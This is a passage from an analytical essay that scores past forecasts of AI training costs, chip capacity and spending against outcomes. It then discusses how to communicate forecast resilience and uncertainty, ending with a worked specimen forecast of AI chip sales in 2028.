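Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, provides figures for pricing two earlier runs in the same way. Dean's breakdown of OpenAI's computing in 2024 is consistent with a run of about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, which would have cost $340 million on H100s. His figures also imply that GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in mid-2022, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or about $35 million on the A100 chips of that time. Dean cites an estimate of around $100 million for GPT-4, which shows how much the result depends on the method.

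| Forecast | Start of 2025 | Error, OOM | September 2026 | Error, OOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament median | $35 million | −1.0 | $40 million | −1.2 |
| Cottier's mixture (0.39), uncorrected costs | $31 million | −1.0 | $140 million | −0.6 |
| Cottier's trend for all systems (0.49), uncorrected costs | $55 million | −0.8 | $370 million | −0.2 |
| Cottier's independent impression (0.3) | $200 million | −0.2 | $650 million | 0.0 |
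| Cottier's all-things-considered view (0.2) | $380 million | 0.0 | $830 million | +0.1 |
| Cotra | $250 million | −0.1 | $1.2 billion | +0.3 |
| Estimated outcome | $340 million | | $630 million | |

(Cotra's $1 billion was for a year later than the tournament's $35 million. Her row works backwards and forwards from the end of 2025 at the growth rates she expected.)

The outcomes are too uncertain to rank forecasters whose errors were 0.3 or less. The tournament's median was clearly too low, by about a factor of ten, partly because the forecasters didn't know how much the largest runs already cost. By Cottier's method, GPT-4 had already cost about as much by mid-2022 as they expected the largest run to cost by the end of 2024. The forecasters could hardly have known this, because OpenAI didn't release GPT-4 until March 2023.

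Some superforecasters had argued that costs were stuck near $10 million. Starting from $10 million instead of $35 million accounts for 0.54 of the error of one order of magnitude. The remaining 0.45 or so comes from expecting too little growth.

Cottier's forecasts succeeded because he doubted his own cost figures and raised the starting cost. Without that correction, his mixture of trends would have forecast 2025 as badly as the tournament did. He made the correction partly because other people had published higher estimates, so deferring to them helped him a great deal in this case.

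### Did the unadjusted growth rate do better?

Cottier's mixture had a growth rate of 0.39 OOM per year, which he cut to 0.3 and then to 0.2. Whether those cuts helped depends on which measurement of actual growth we use:

- Between the two outcomes in the table, costs grew by only 0.16 OOM per year.
- From GPT-4 in mid-2022 to GPT-6 Astra, they grew by about 0.30.
- Cottier and his co-authors found 0.38 for frontier models from 2016, in their 2024 study.
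- Epoch AI's dashboard gives 0.54 for leading language models since 2020. Growth from Minerva, the most expensive system in Cottier's original data, to GPT-6 Astra is also 0.54.

The table gives the logarithmic score, in nats, that each forecast would get for each of these rates, calculated by treating Cottier's 90% intervals as normal distributions around his central estimates. Higher scores are better.

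| Forecast | Growth is 0.16 | Growth is 0.30 | Growth is 0.38 | Growth is 0.54 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted mixture, 0.39 | −0.5 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Independent impression, 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.1 | −2.0 |
| All-things-considered view, 0.2 | 1.7 | 0.5 | −2.5 | −13.8 |

The unadjusted mixture scores best at the two higher rates, though only just at 0.38. It never scores very badly, because its interval runs from 0.13 to 0.55. The final view's interval of 0.1 to 0.3 misses both of the higher rates. The −13.8 shouldn't be taken literally, since it depends on the thin tail of a normal distribution. But the score would have been −2.4 if Cottier had kept the mixture's width when he lowered the centre to 0.2, so most of the loss came from narrowing the interval.

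None of the four rates is an ideal test. The 0.38 rate mostly covers years before Cottier made his forecast, so it is mainly a better measurement of past growth. The 0.16 rate comes from two rough estimates less than two years apart, and if either is off by a factor of two, the rate changes by 0.18. The 0.30 and 0.54 rates differ largely because Cottier's data did not include GPT-4. Measuring from Minerva counts the jump to GPT-4 as later growth, although the two models date from about the same time.

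A more basic difficulty is that Cottier's 0.2 was an average for the whole period until transformative AI, so a few fast years can't refute it. They do make it less likely to hold, because later growth would have to be slower to bring the average down.

### The AI 2027 forecast of computing capacity

Dean's forecast is easier to check because he gave figures for each year. In April 2025, he expected the world's AI computing capacity to grow by about 2.25× a year, from 10 million to 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027.

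Dean reached his estimate by looking for bottlenecks. The factories that process silicon had spare capacity, but AI chips also need advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. The main suppliers of both were planning for growth of about 1.6× a year. Dean thought they would beat their plans and double output each year, then divided by 1.2 because the newer chips are harder to make, which gave about 1.65×. Multiplying this by Epoch AI's historical trend in chip efficiency, 1.35× a year, gives roughly 2.25× a year.

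| End of year | Dean's forecast | Chips sold so far | Chips running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18 million | 20 million | 12 to 16 million |
| 2026 | 40 million | 52 to 60 million (projected) | 42 to 46 million (projected) |

The 2025 figures come from Epoch AI, which assumes that chips start running one or two quarters after they are sold. The low estimate of 2026 sales is based on the stock growing 2.6× this year, the latest yearly growth figure for computing capacity in Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. The high estimate is based on the stock tripling again. Both projections for running chips use a delay of one quarter.

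Dean's forecast of 18 million was very close, falling between the estimates for chips sold and chips running. The data aren't precise enough to show a clear miss. Most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* extend about 1.5× in either direction, or 0.18 orders of magnitude, whereas 18 million and 20 million differ by only 0.05 orders of magnitude.

But Dean overestimated the starting stock and underestimated growth, and these errors partly cancelled. He thought the world already had 8.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, so he was forecasting growth of 2.1× for 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled that year, which puts it at less than 7 million at the start. Some of the difference between the two starting figures comes from older chips, because Epoch's records for Nvidia begin in 2022 and those for most other makers in 2024, while Dean put the stock at 4 million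 by the end of 2023.

Comparing only new chips avoids that problem. Dean and Epoch AI both put new supply in 2024 at roughly 5 million H100-equivalents. For 2025, Dean expected 11 million, and Epoch AI's figures imply about 13 million. He expected new supply to grow 2.2× that year, while Epoch AI estimates 2.7×, so his growth forecast was about 0.09 orders of magnitude too low.

The 2026 figures also suggest that Dean's forecast is good but slightly slow. One report would make it look much slower, but the report counts some sites still under construction, so the world total it implies is probably too high. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) put the capacity of more than 60 huge sites in July at about 12 million H100s, or roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. That implies a world total of 44 million, more than Dean expected by December.

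If 52 to 60 million H100-equivalents have been sold by the end of this year, the total needs to grow only 1.7× to 1.9× in 2027 to reach Dean's 100 million on time. His forecast would be about right even if growth slowed markedly.

Dean was also fairly accurate about the leading company, which he expected to use an average of 1 million H100-equivalents during 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI went from 386,000 at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million (90% interval 1.25 million to 2.19 million) a year later. Steady growth between those figures would give an average of about 900,000. Dean expected the leader's computing power to grow 3.4× a year, but OpenAI's grew about 4.5× in 2025. His starting estimate of 460,000 was high, which again made up for the low growth rate in his forecast.

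### Forecasts of spending

Spending on data centres has grown faster than Dean expected. He forecast $400 billion for AI data centres in 2025, $600 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI expected AI capital spending to approach a yearly rate of $1 trillion during 2026. The Carnegie Endowment estimates $670 billion this year for the biggest US technology companies alone, which is more than Dean forecast for the whole world.

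The companies' own spending plans were also too low, even for the year ahead. Dean collected four companies' announced spending for 2025: $100 billion from Amazon, $80 billion from Microsoft, $75 billion from Google and $65 billion from Meta. The total, $320 billion, was 42% more than the $226 billion they had spent in 2024. According to Epoch AI, capital spending by the largest cloud companies rose by 70% in 2025. If these four companies' spending grew at that rate, it reached about $384 billion, so the announced total was 17% too low, an error of −0.08 OOM. This estimate is approximate because Epoch's group of companies may be slightly different.

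Company plans are usually among the best evidence for the next year or two, and a 17% error is small. But if a forecaster had projected the announced growth of 42% a year for five years instead of 70%, the error would have compounded to a factor of 2.5.

Dean did better at forecasting a single AI developer's spending. He forecast that the leading company would spend $16 billion on computing in 2025 and $40 billion in 2026. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, has testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. Josh You reported in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion.

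### Todd's review of AI forecasts

The widest comparison of forecasters so far is Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), which scored his own forecasts and those of several groups against 18 months of AI progress. Todd, a writer on AI, had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility. He found that superforecasters and the general public had been the most pessimistic, followed by AI experts, while leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. He suggests that if those leaders said something would happen in six months, it was reasonable to expect it in six to 18 months.

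Much of his evidence comes from LEAP, a forecasting panel run by the institute behind the 2022 tournament. Todd joined it in August 2025. These were the main results:

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
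| Length of task AI completes with 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

For test scores, measuring the error in time is often more informative. Todd expected 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, and AI was close to that score more than three years early. AI researchers' forecasts for mathematics were off by much more. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 of them, the median date for AI to solve a famous unsolved problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027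 at only 7%.

His five numerical forecasts on the panel give a small test of calibration. Three outcomes fell inside his intervals or seemed likely to, and the other two forecasts were far too slow. If these were 90% intervals and the outcomes were independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would miss at least two of five about 8% of the time. Correlation between the outcomes would raise that probability, so the result is only a mild sign of overconfidence.

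AI capabilities had been improving faster since 2024, but in early 2025 it was unclear whether this would last. Todd explains that his forecasts were too slow because they were often halfway between the faster trend and the older one (a *k* of about 0.5), while progress stayed on the faster trend. By the end of 2025 he had given the recent trend more weight, and his forecasts improved.

The forecaster may be too hard on himself. If he thought the two trends were equally likely to continue, a forecast halfway between them was sure to miss, but it minimised the expected squared error. His clearer mistake was giving intervals that excluded what the faster trend would produce. A linear pool with half its weight on the faster trend would have had a log score at most 0.7 nats worse than a forecast with all its weight on that trend.

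His review also includes forecasts that weren't too slow. Like most forecasters, he expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and he was right. His median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high. Todd also reports that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the pace described in AI 2027, one of the fastest well-known scenarios. But AI 2027 was too slow on revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

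### Do trends beat experts?

Models beat experts on energy costs, the tournament's forecasters underestimated training costs by a factor of ten, and Todd would have done better had he trusted the faster trend from the start. These results favor extending the recent trend, but they are limited evidence for doing only that, because most of them come from the same AI boom, and in a boom the people who forecast the fastest growth will usually look best.

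Suppose a forecaster thinks two theories about fast-growing fields are equally likely. A fast trend lasts another few years in 70% of fields according to the first theory, and in 30% according to the second. Seeing the trend last in one randomly chosen field multiplies the odds on the first theory by 0.7 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 2.3, which raises its probability from 50% to 70%. If she treats ten outcomes from that field as ten separate tests, she multiplies the odds by 2.3 ten times and ends up 99.98% sure of the first theory.

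Even moving to 70% would be too much if she chose the field because it was booming. A booming field would have passed the test under either theory, so she can't learn from its success how often trends last. People score AI forecasts in 2026 largely because AI has grown so much, and few go back to check old growth forecasts for technologies that stalled.

Samples chosen with less regard to the outcome support more caution about extrapolating trends. Letting trends fade made forecasts more accurate in Gardner and McKenzie's business and economic series, and most of a country's unusual growth disappeared by the next decade in Pritchett and Summers's data. These samples include cases that stalled as well as cases that kept growing, and a test of trend extrapolation needs both.

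The result of extending a trend also depends on which period's growth is extended, even within the AI boom. Sales of computing capacity grew sixfold in 2023. A forecaster who extended that rate for two years from the start of 2024 would have predicted 36-fold growth. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* puts actual growth at 2.5× a year, or about sixfold over the two years, so the forecast would have been nearly six times too high. That is a larger error than Dean made in either direction.

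The same rule would have worked well a year later. In Dean's data, the supply of new chips grew 2.5× in 2024. Extending that rate gives 12.5 million H100-equivalents for 2025. Dean estimated 11 million by studying packaging and memory, and the actual figure was 13 million. Whether the trend was more accurate than the expert therefore depended on whether the forecast started in 2024 or 2025.

A fair test would set the rule for choosing cases beforehand. A researcher could list every industry that had grown by at least 50% a year for three years as of some past date, whatever happened to it next. She could then compare how well the recent trend, the historical average and expert forecasts published at the time predicted growth several years ahead, counting industries that rose and fell together as one case. None of the AI forecasts above comes from a sample like that.

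Some of the forecasters' errors would have been errors even in a slump. Many tournament forecasters worked from outdated prices, and the group badly underestimated what the largest runs already cost. Cottier narrowed his interval without learning anything that made growth more certain. Dean's starting level and growth rate were both wrong, which was hard to see because the forecast matched the actual figure in 2025. Forecasters can fix such mistakes without knowing how long the boom will last.

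## How should a best guess be stated when it could easily change?

Cottier called his growth forecasts "less robust" than his measurements, because new evidence or arguments could easily change them a lot. The forecasts were about the future and relied heavily on intuition. But the interval around his final rate was less than half as wide as his starting interval. The interval describes how much the outcome might vary, while his warning was about how much the forecast itself might change. These are easy to confuse, and if a forecaster states only one, readers have to guess the other.

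### Two coins at 50%

Suppose a laboratory has tested one coin thousands of times and found it fair. Nobody has tested a second coin, and you think every bias it could have is equally likely. You would give each coin a 50% chance of landing heads on the next toss.

Now you toss each coin ten times and get eight heads. Your probability for the tested coin hardly moves. For the other coin, the probability of heads after *h* heads in *n* tosses is

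(*h* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2),

which is 9 ÷ 12, or 75%.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms called this kind of stability resilience. In *Causal Necessity* (1980), he measured it by the largest change that any item on a list of possible evidence would cause:

resilience = 1 − max |P(*H*) − P(*H* | *E*)|.

If the only item on the list is eight heads in ten tosses, the tested coin scores about 1 and the unexamined coin 0.75. Because the score depends on the list, a forecaster who calls an estimate resilient should say what evidence it is resilient to. *How Probabilities Reflect Evidence* (2005), by another philosopher, James Joyce, distinguishes the balance of the evidence from its weight. The balance determines the probability. The weight is roughly the amount of relevant evidence, and it tends to determine how stable the probability is.

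The difference between the tested coin and the unexamined one doesn't matter for a bet on a single toss, but it does for a bet on ten. The chance of eight or more heads in ten tosses is 5% with the tested coin and 27% with the unexamined one, because an unknown bias affects every toss. Growth forecasts resemble the ten tosses, since an error in the growth rate repeats every year.

Width and resilience are also linked by a formula. If the best guess is the mean of the distribution, then

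variance now = expected variance after the evidence + variance of the revised best guess.

Suppose two forecasters both expect growth of 0.30 OOM per year, with a standard deviation of 0.20. One expects next year's data to move her best guess by about 0.05, which would leave a standard deviation of 0.19. The other expects the data to move his by 0.15, which would leave 0.13. They would publish the same interval, but the second forecast is much less resilient.

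The formula also implies that the typical revision to a forecast can't be larger than the forecast's standard deviation. For Cottier's final interval of 0.1 to 0.3, the standard deviation was about 0.06. If he thought new arguments could easily move his forecast by 0.1, back up to his independent impression, his interval was too narrow.

A forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of her next revision. If she expects to raise her forecast later, she should raise it now. But she shouldn't account for every possible change of mind. *Disentangling some important forecasting concepts/terms* points out that she should ignore the small chance that a brain injury will ruin her judgement and change her answer.

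### How forecasters have marked the difference

Rounding is the most common way to signal that a best guess could easily change, but it's a poor one. Cottier gave the growth rate for large systems to one significant figure because he had few systems and a wide interval. He also gave his forecasts to one significant figure, but he had described those as not robust. A reader can't tell from the rounding alone whether an estimate has a wide interval or isn't robust. Rounding also loses information. Rates of 0.15 and 0.25 both round to 0.2, but they lead to levels that differ tenfold after ten years.

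Cottier later removed the extrapolated lines from his charts so that nobody would take them for reliable predictions. He also rewrote a summary point that had stated only his best guess for future growth, to give the years when spending would cross a threshold under different assumptions.

Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla called their figures for training compute "projections, not predictions", meaning that the figures showed what 70 years of trends would imply if extended naively, not what anyone should expect all things considered. But Epoch AI also published a date from the same simulations, August 2046, for reaching one of Cotra's compute thresholds, with a 95% interval from June 2039 to July 2060. Most readers will take a date with a 95% interval as a prediction, despite the note above it that the figures are projections.

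The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses separate scales for likelihood and confidence. On the likelihood scale, "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" means at least 90%. The confidence scale runs from "very low" to "very high" and describes the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. A forecaster using both scales can call something likely with low confidence. However, readers tend to take "very likely" to mean something like 65% to 75%, well below the IPCC's definition.

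### The case against a single number

Under deep uncertainty, a single number doesn't show how much people disagree, and a plan based on it may not suit any future that anyone expects.

Suppose a power company has to decide how much capacity to build for data centres. In five years, demand will be 2 gigawatts if the AI boom ends soon and 10 if it continues. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the average is 6 gigawatts. The invented figures below give each plan's loss under each outcome, in billions of dollars, compared with the best plan for that outcome.

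| Plan | Boom ends | Boom continues |
|---|---|---|
| Build 2 gigawatts | 0 | 8 |
| Build 6 gigawatts | 4 | 4 |
| Build 10 gigawatts | 8 | 0 |
| Build 2 and prepare sites for 8 more | 1 | 2 |

Building for the average loses $4 billion whether or not the boom continues. The staged plan never loses more than $2 billion, and it has the lowest expected loss for any probability of a continued boom between about 14% and 78%. If the company's advisers all give probabilities in that range, the company can prepare the sites without settling their disagreement.

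Robert Lempert and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, developed this idea into a method called robust decision making. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Lempert, Popper and Bankes describe testing a plan against many computer-generated futures, looking for the conditions in which it fails, and changing the plan to cope with them. Analysts can do this without first agreeing on a forecast.

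In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (2020), the economist Charles Manski argues that policy analysts often reach exact predictions by making assumptions they can't defend. He would rather they published the range that weaker, more credible assumptions allow. One of his examples is the US Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of a bill ten years ahead as a single figure.

In *Radical Uncertainty*, Kay and King (2020) reject the use of probabilities for many one-off events. They discuss how President Obama's advisers gave him estimates ranging from 30% or 40% to 95% that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan. Kay and King argue that such figures disguised the fact that nobody knew.

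According to *Communicating Uncertainty*, some experts worry that spelling out the uncertainty in their own numbers conveys more precision than they have.

### The case for giving one anyway

If the power company builds only 2 gigawatts, it is still acting as though the chance of a continued boom is below 14%. Choosing the plan with the smallest worst-case loss also involves a judgment about probability, because the result depends on which futures the company lists. If it added one in which demand reaches 50 gigawatts, a different plan may have the smallest worst-case loss, so leaving that future out amounts to giving it no weight.

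The example is also a stronger argument against averages than against forecasts. The average of six gigawatts was misleading because demand was never going to be near it. A linear pool would have shown the two peaks.

Using a set of probabilities instead of a single one can prevent a person from learning. Someone who has never seen the second coin might refuse to say 50% and instead accept every starting opinion about its bias, including opinions that even a thousand tosses would barely change. After those tosses, the set would still include nearly every probability of heads, so the person would have learned nothing. To learn, they have to exclude some opinions at the start, and which ones to exclude is as debatable as which single probability to choose.

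Tetlock and Gardner (2015), in *Superforecasting*, stress that nobody can score a vague forecast. In 1951, US intelligence analysts agreed to write that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When one of them, Sherman Kent, asked his colleagues what odds they had had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Tetlock and Gardner also think Obama should have combined his advisers' estimates of the chance that bin Laden was in the compound in Pakistan, which would have given him a probability well above 50%.

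A good forecaster's precision also carries information. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) studied nearly 900,000 forecasts from Tetlock's geopolitical tournaments. Rounding the forecasts to the broad categories that intelligence agencies use made them less accurate.

Gregory Lewis, who argued for epistemic modesty, suggests a compromise in which the forecaster gives a precise estimate and says how resilient it is. A forecaster might write "37%, but another hour's thought could easily double or halve it". The precise figure could still mislead, since someone who hears "a 12.4% chance of famine" will reasonably assume that the speaker has studied the country. The caveat corrects that impression if people repeat it along with the figure.

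Readers can also score a forecaster's claim about how resilient her estimates are. If she says that a year of data will typically move them by a factor of 1.5, readers can compare this with the size of her next twenty revisions.

I think the objection is valid when a forecast is given only as an average, but mostly not when it is given as a distribution with a statement of how easily new evidence could change it. The objection still carries some weight when the decision-maker can act in stages, because they may then need only a rough range of probabilities, though someone still has to estimate that range.

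### titotal and the AI Futures Project

In 2025 this disagreement became a public argument about a forecasting model. The AI Futures Project had published the model alongside its AI 2027 scenario to predict when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. This is an AI that can do any coding task the best engineers at an AI company do, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler version of the model extended a trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. It gave 45% weight to growth in which each doubling of that length takes less time than the last.

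*A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, by a computational physicist who writes as titotal (2025), objects to this assumption and to much else. It argues that a model needs a strong theoretical basis or a good fit to past data before anyone uses it for decisions, and that this one had neither. titotal had seen people base life decisions on it. The critique offers no alternative forecast, because titotal thought precise yearly predictions would only make people overconfident, and instead recommends plans that would still work under extreme uncertainty.

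The AI Futures Project accepted some of titotal's criticisms. Fixing one error in the code moved the median date for a superhuman coder by about nine months. According to *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, all the corrections from titotal and another critic, plus a few of the team's own, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

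A forecast that can fall by 25 percentage points after people check the code and assumptions isn't resilient. The original distribution put about 45% of its probability after 2027, but a reader who saw 55% couldn't tell that a few months of checking might lower it to 30%.

The team had the better argument on whether to publish numbers at all. Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, pointed out that someone who ignores AI when deciding whether to go to law school is implicitly assuming that it won't transform legal work soon. He also noted that "extreme uncertainty" is too vague to act on. It could mean that human-level AI is equally likely to arrive in each of the next 1,000 years, which makes the chance within ten years 1%, or it could mean giving some weight to the views of the heads of AI companies, which makes the chance far higher.

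Publishing the model also let people disagree with specific assumptions and test the effect of changing them, which they couldn't do with an intuition. *The practical value of flawed models*, which admires titotal's critique, says its author had already found the accelerating growth suspicious and set its probability to about zero in the code to see what happened.

The team's next model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), presents its forecast better by giving the model's output separately from the forecasters' all-things-considered views. Lifland moved the median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. He also raised the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. He had made a similar adjustment to the earlier model's output, from December 2028 to 2030.

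The new model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one. The team's views changed more because of better modelling than because of new evidence about AI. So a forecaster who lists only future data among the things that could change a forecast may be leaving out the larger source of revisions.

### A specimen forecast

The following illustrative forecast uses weights chosen by judgement to estimate how much AI computing capacity chip makers will sell in the fourth quarter of 2028. It measures capacity in H100-equivalents, using Epoch AI's database, which covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei and compares chips by their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic.

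The starting level is about 10 million H100-equivalents for the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's estimates for individual chips add up to 3.9 million a year earlier, and sales have been growing about 2.5× a year. Shipments of Google's chips roughly support this growth rate. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which produces them, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in its third quarter of 2026, about 2.5 times as many as in the third quarter of 2025. But those shipments had doubled in a single quarter, so the comparison is noisy.

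| Estimate | OOM per year | Sales in the fourth quarter of 2028 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent trend | 0.40 | 79 million | 50% |
| Expert estimate | 0.28 | 43 million | 35% |
| Historical average | 0.18 | 25 million | 15% |

The recent trend, which Epoch AI puts at 2.5× a year since 2024, gets the most weight because the forecast covers only two and a quarter years and companies have already committed much of the money. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, which is the same rate. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, OpenAI's internal plans may also imply growth of about 2.5× a year to 2027.

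**Expert estimate.** Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, expects the US data-centre buildout to require about $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032. Five large technology companies spent over $400 billion in 2025 and should spend over $800 billion this year. If their spending roughly equals the US total in those two years, US spending needs to grow by only about 19% a year afterwards to reach $10.3 trillion. Venkat Somala of Epoch AI estimates that each dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more performance every year. Combining the 19% and 49% growth rates gives 0.25 OOM per year. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected in June that the big cloud companies' spending would rise from $770 billion this year to over $1 trillion in 2027. With the same 49% gain, that gives at least 0.29 OOM per year. The specimen uses 0.28.

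The historical average, 0.18 orders of magnitude per year before 2010, gets a low weight because capacity growth would slow to that rate by 2028 only if spending almost immediately stopped growing faster than the economy.

The forecast is a linear pool (a weighted average of probability distributions) of the trend, expert and historical-average estimates, on a logarithmic scale. The standard deviation is 0.20 orders of magnitude around the trend and expert estimates, which covers errors in both the starting level and the growth rate. It is 0.35 around the historical average, because a boom that ends may turn into a slump. The forecast has a median of 57 million and a 90% interval of 16 million to 145 million. The table below lists the weights in the order trend, expert, historical average.

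| Weights | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 35%, 15% (the forecast) | 57 million | 16 to 145 million |
| Equal | 47 million | 11 to 135 million |
| 80%, 15%, 5% | 71 million | 25 to 160 million |
| 77%, 0%, 23% (before deference) | 69 million | 14 to 160 million |

The last row leaves out the expert estimate and keeps the ratio between the other two weights. Including the expert estimate lowers the median by about a sixth. This reduction counts as deference to the experts because the example forecast accepts their spending projections without checking them.

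Converting the forecast to dollars is a useful check. At Epoch AI's chip prices, the capacity sold in the third quarter of 2025 cost about $51 billion. If performance per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year, the median forecast implies spending of about $205 billion a quarter by the end of 2028. The top of the interval implies more than $2 trillion a year on chips alone, which seems possible but hard to finance.

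In words, the forecast might read:

> AI chips sold in the last quarter of 2028 will have the computing power of about 57 million H100s (90% interval: 16 million to 145 million). Learning which of the three growth rates is right would typically raise or lower the central estimate by a factor of 1.5.

The factor of 1.5 is the spread between the three central estimates, weighted as above. It covers only the case where one of them is right, so it leaves out errors in the method, such as a wrong starting level.

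Some evidence would change the forecast before 2028:

- **Sales in the third quarter of 2027.** The recent trend implies 25 million H100-equivalents and the historical average 15 million. If forecasts one year ahead are typically off by 0.1 orders of magnitude, or somewhat more for the historical average, a result of 25 million would raise the median to roughly 70 million. A result of 15 million would lower it to roughly 30 million.
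- **Spending plans for 2027.** About $1.3 trillion from the big cloud companies would match their recent growth of 70% a year. About $800 billion would be close to the historical average.
- **Borrowing.** Van Nieuwerburgh reports that the five companies' capital spending should exceed their combined operating cash flow this year for the first time, so growth increasingly depends on lenders and outside investors. The specimen gives only a 2% chance that sales at the end of 2028 will be below today's level. Signs that lenders were pulling back would be a good reason to raise it.
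- **A different measure.** If chip makers put most of their effort into memory or 4-bit arithmetic, capacity measured in 8-bit operations could fall short of the forecast while the chips' usefulness for running AI kept growing quickly.
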